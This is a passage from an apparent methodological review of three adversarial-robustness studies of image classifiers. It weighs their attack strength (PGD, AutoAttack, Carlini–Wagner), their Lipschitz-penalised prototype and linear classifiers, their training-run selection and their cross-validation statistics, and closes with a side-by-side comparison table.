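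PGD alone would have overestimated the ordinary network's accuracy by at least 18 points at a relative budget of 0.1. Twenty runs of 1,000 PGD steps (20,000 steps per image) had a success rate of 9.79%, while AutoAttack's was 28.01%. Johnson and Rim also tested the penalised network on images made for other networks. At a budget of 0.075, its accuracy was 94.94% under direct attack, 97.28% on images made for a second penalised network and 98.47% on images made for the ordinary one. These results show no sign of masked gradients, but images made for the two PGD-trained networks would have tested this comparison more closely.

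The penalised network was the best of 25 random initialisations, chosen by validation accuracy. Johnson and Rim describe no such selection for the PGD-trained networks. Such selection matters most when the attack is weak, because adversarial accuracy is then almost the same as clean accuracy. At 0.002, the penalised network classifies 14 more images correctly than the three-step network, but it already leads by 10 without an attack.

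Johnson and Rim say the margins at individual budgets need replication across random seeds. Attacking all 25 penalised networks and a similar number of PGD-trained ones would show whether the methods themselves, not just these networks, perform equally well at small budgets. The 35-point lead is much less likely to disappear. Even if each method's accuracy had a standard deviation of 5 points between training runs, that lead would be about five times the standard deviation of the difference between one run of each method.

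### Prototype classifiers with and without a Lipschitz penalty

Khan and colleagues studied networks that turn an image into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and then classify the embedding. Their prototype classifier assigns the image to the class whose stored example, or prototype, has the nearest embedding. Small changes to the image should be less harmful if they can't move the embedding far, so the training penalty discourages large movements. For each training image $x$, they create a noisy copy $y$ and add

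$$\max\{0,\; \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(y) \rVert_2^2 - L^2\,\lVert x - y \rVert_2^2\},$$

where $\phi$ is the embedding network and $L = 0.032$ is the most that it should stretch any distance. This is called a Lipschitz penalty, after the mathematical term for such a limit.

Khan and colleagues combined three kinds of classifier with embedding networks trained with and without the penalty. Comparing the penalised prototype classifier with an ordinary linear one would change both the classifier and the penalty. The most closely matched pair is the linear classifier with and without the penalty, since both versions train in a single stage with the same architecture, optimiser and number of epochs. The prototype pair also differs only in the penalty, but each network needs a second stage of training to fit its prototypes. Khan and colleagues show most of the accuracies under attack only in plots,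 and they give more numbers in the text for the prototype pair than for the linear pair.

The PGD attack used the $\ell_\infty$ norm, one random start, and a step size of $2.5\epsilon/T$, where the number of steps $T$ was 40 on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. A second attack, by Carlini and Wagner, searched for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that causes an error. The table shows each result without the penalty and then with it.

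| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, clean accuracy | 98.24%, 98.36% | 78.97%, 76.31% | 73.20%, 65.19% |
| Prototype, clean accuracy | 97.82%, 98.09% | 79.18%, 76.49% | 76.40%, 67.19% |
| Prototype, average $\ell_2$ change needed | 1.57, 2.93 | 0.194, 0.194 | 0.387, 0.414 |

On MNIST, the penalty helped both pairs. The prototype classifier's accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.20 rose from near zero to about 53%. For the linear pair, the average $\ell_2$ change needed to cause an error rose from 0.91 to 1.79. Khan and colleagues conclude that combining a prototype classifier with the penalty is promising, but acknowledge that the gains are smaller under PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack than under FGSM.

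The full curves are most useful where the penalty lowers clean accuracy. Khan and colleagues write in their results that the penalised linear classifier is clearly ahead at small budgets on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, but in their discussion they write that its improvement is confined to MNIST. These statements are compatible only if the second refers to larger budgets. On Imagenette, they also found the penalised version marginally worse under stronger attacks, so its curve would start 8 points behind, move ahead and then fall behind again. Publishing the plotted values would show where the curves cross and how far apart they get between crossings.

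Khan and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They split the training images into five parts, trained every model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set. Each fold therefore gives a gap between two newly trained networks on the same test images, much as a paired seed does.

Khan and colleagues report the standard deviation of each network's accuracy across folds, but not that of the gap. The gap's standard deviation can't exceed the sum of the other two, which is enough to test some differences. For the linear pair's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, the standard deviations are 0.49 and 0.99 points, so that of the gap is at most 1.48. The penalty's cost of 2.66 points then has a $t$ of at least

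$$\frac{2.66}{1.48/\sqrt{5}} = 4.0,$$

which is above the threshold of 2.78 for five pairs. Any two training sets share three of their four parts, which probably makes this $t$ somewhat too high. On MNIST, the prototype pair's 53-point lead at 0.20 is so large that the gaps could have a standard deviation of 20 points and still give a $t$ of 5.9.

Attack slack is a more serious concern than retraining for the size of that lead. At 0.20, the penalised prototype classifier had about 81% accuracy under FGSM and 53% under 40-step PGD. Since the extra steps made so much difference, a longer attack with more restarts might well lower its accuracy further. The unpenalised classifier's accuracy is already near zero, so a stronger attack could only shrink the gap. To prove that the penalised classifier is more robust, a verifier would need to certify it on only slightly more images than the unpenalised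 one still classifies correctly under attack.

In preliminary experiments, Khan and colleagues found that they had mistakenly included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attack maximised. This weakened the attack and made the network look much more robust than it was. They removed the penalty from that loss before running the reported tests.

The evidence on the other two datasets is weaker. On CIFAR-10, the penalised prototype classifier did better than the unpenalised one under PGD, but the Carlini–Wagner attack showed no difference between them. Both results could be right, because the attacks use different norms, or PGD may overestimate the penalised network's robustness by more. Training also only partly produced the intended difference between the classifiers, since 95% of the noisy pairs still exceeded the stretching limit on CIFAR-10, compared with 25% on MNIST. On Imagenette,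 the average change needed rose by 0.027 with the penalty, but the figure for the ordinary linear classifier moved from 0.36 to 0.46 between two runs.

Khan and colleagues leave AutoAttack for future work. Running its $\ell_\infty$ version on both networks in every fold, and reporting the five gaps in adversarial accuracy, would settle whether the penalty helps on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette.

### The three studies side by side

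| | Takahashi and colleagues | Johnson and Rim | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget range | $\ell_\infty$, 0.5/255 to 4/255 for the Tiny ImageNet pair | Relative $\ell_2$, 0.002 to 0.150; $\ell_\infty$, 0.010 to 0.150 | $\ell_\infty$, 0 to 0.4 on MNIST and 0 to 17/255 on the others |
| Convergence check | Three random starts, but not on Tiny ImageNet; no test of more steps | AutoAttack compared with long PGD runs; no larger attack than AutoAttack | None; one random start |
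| Second kind of attack | AutoAttack and Carlini–Wagner on ViT and DiffViT | AutoAttack's four attacks, and images made for other networks | Carlini–Wagner; no AutoAttack |
| Discordant counts | Not reported | Not reported, but error totals settle some comparisons | Not reported |
| Repeated training | Not reported | Best of 25 penalised networks; spread not reported | Five folds; spread reported for each network but not for the gap |
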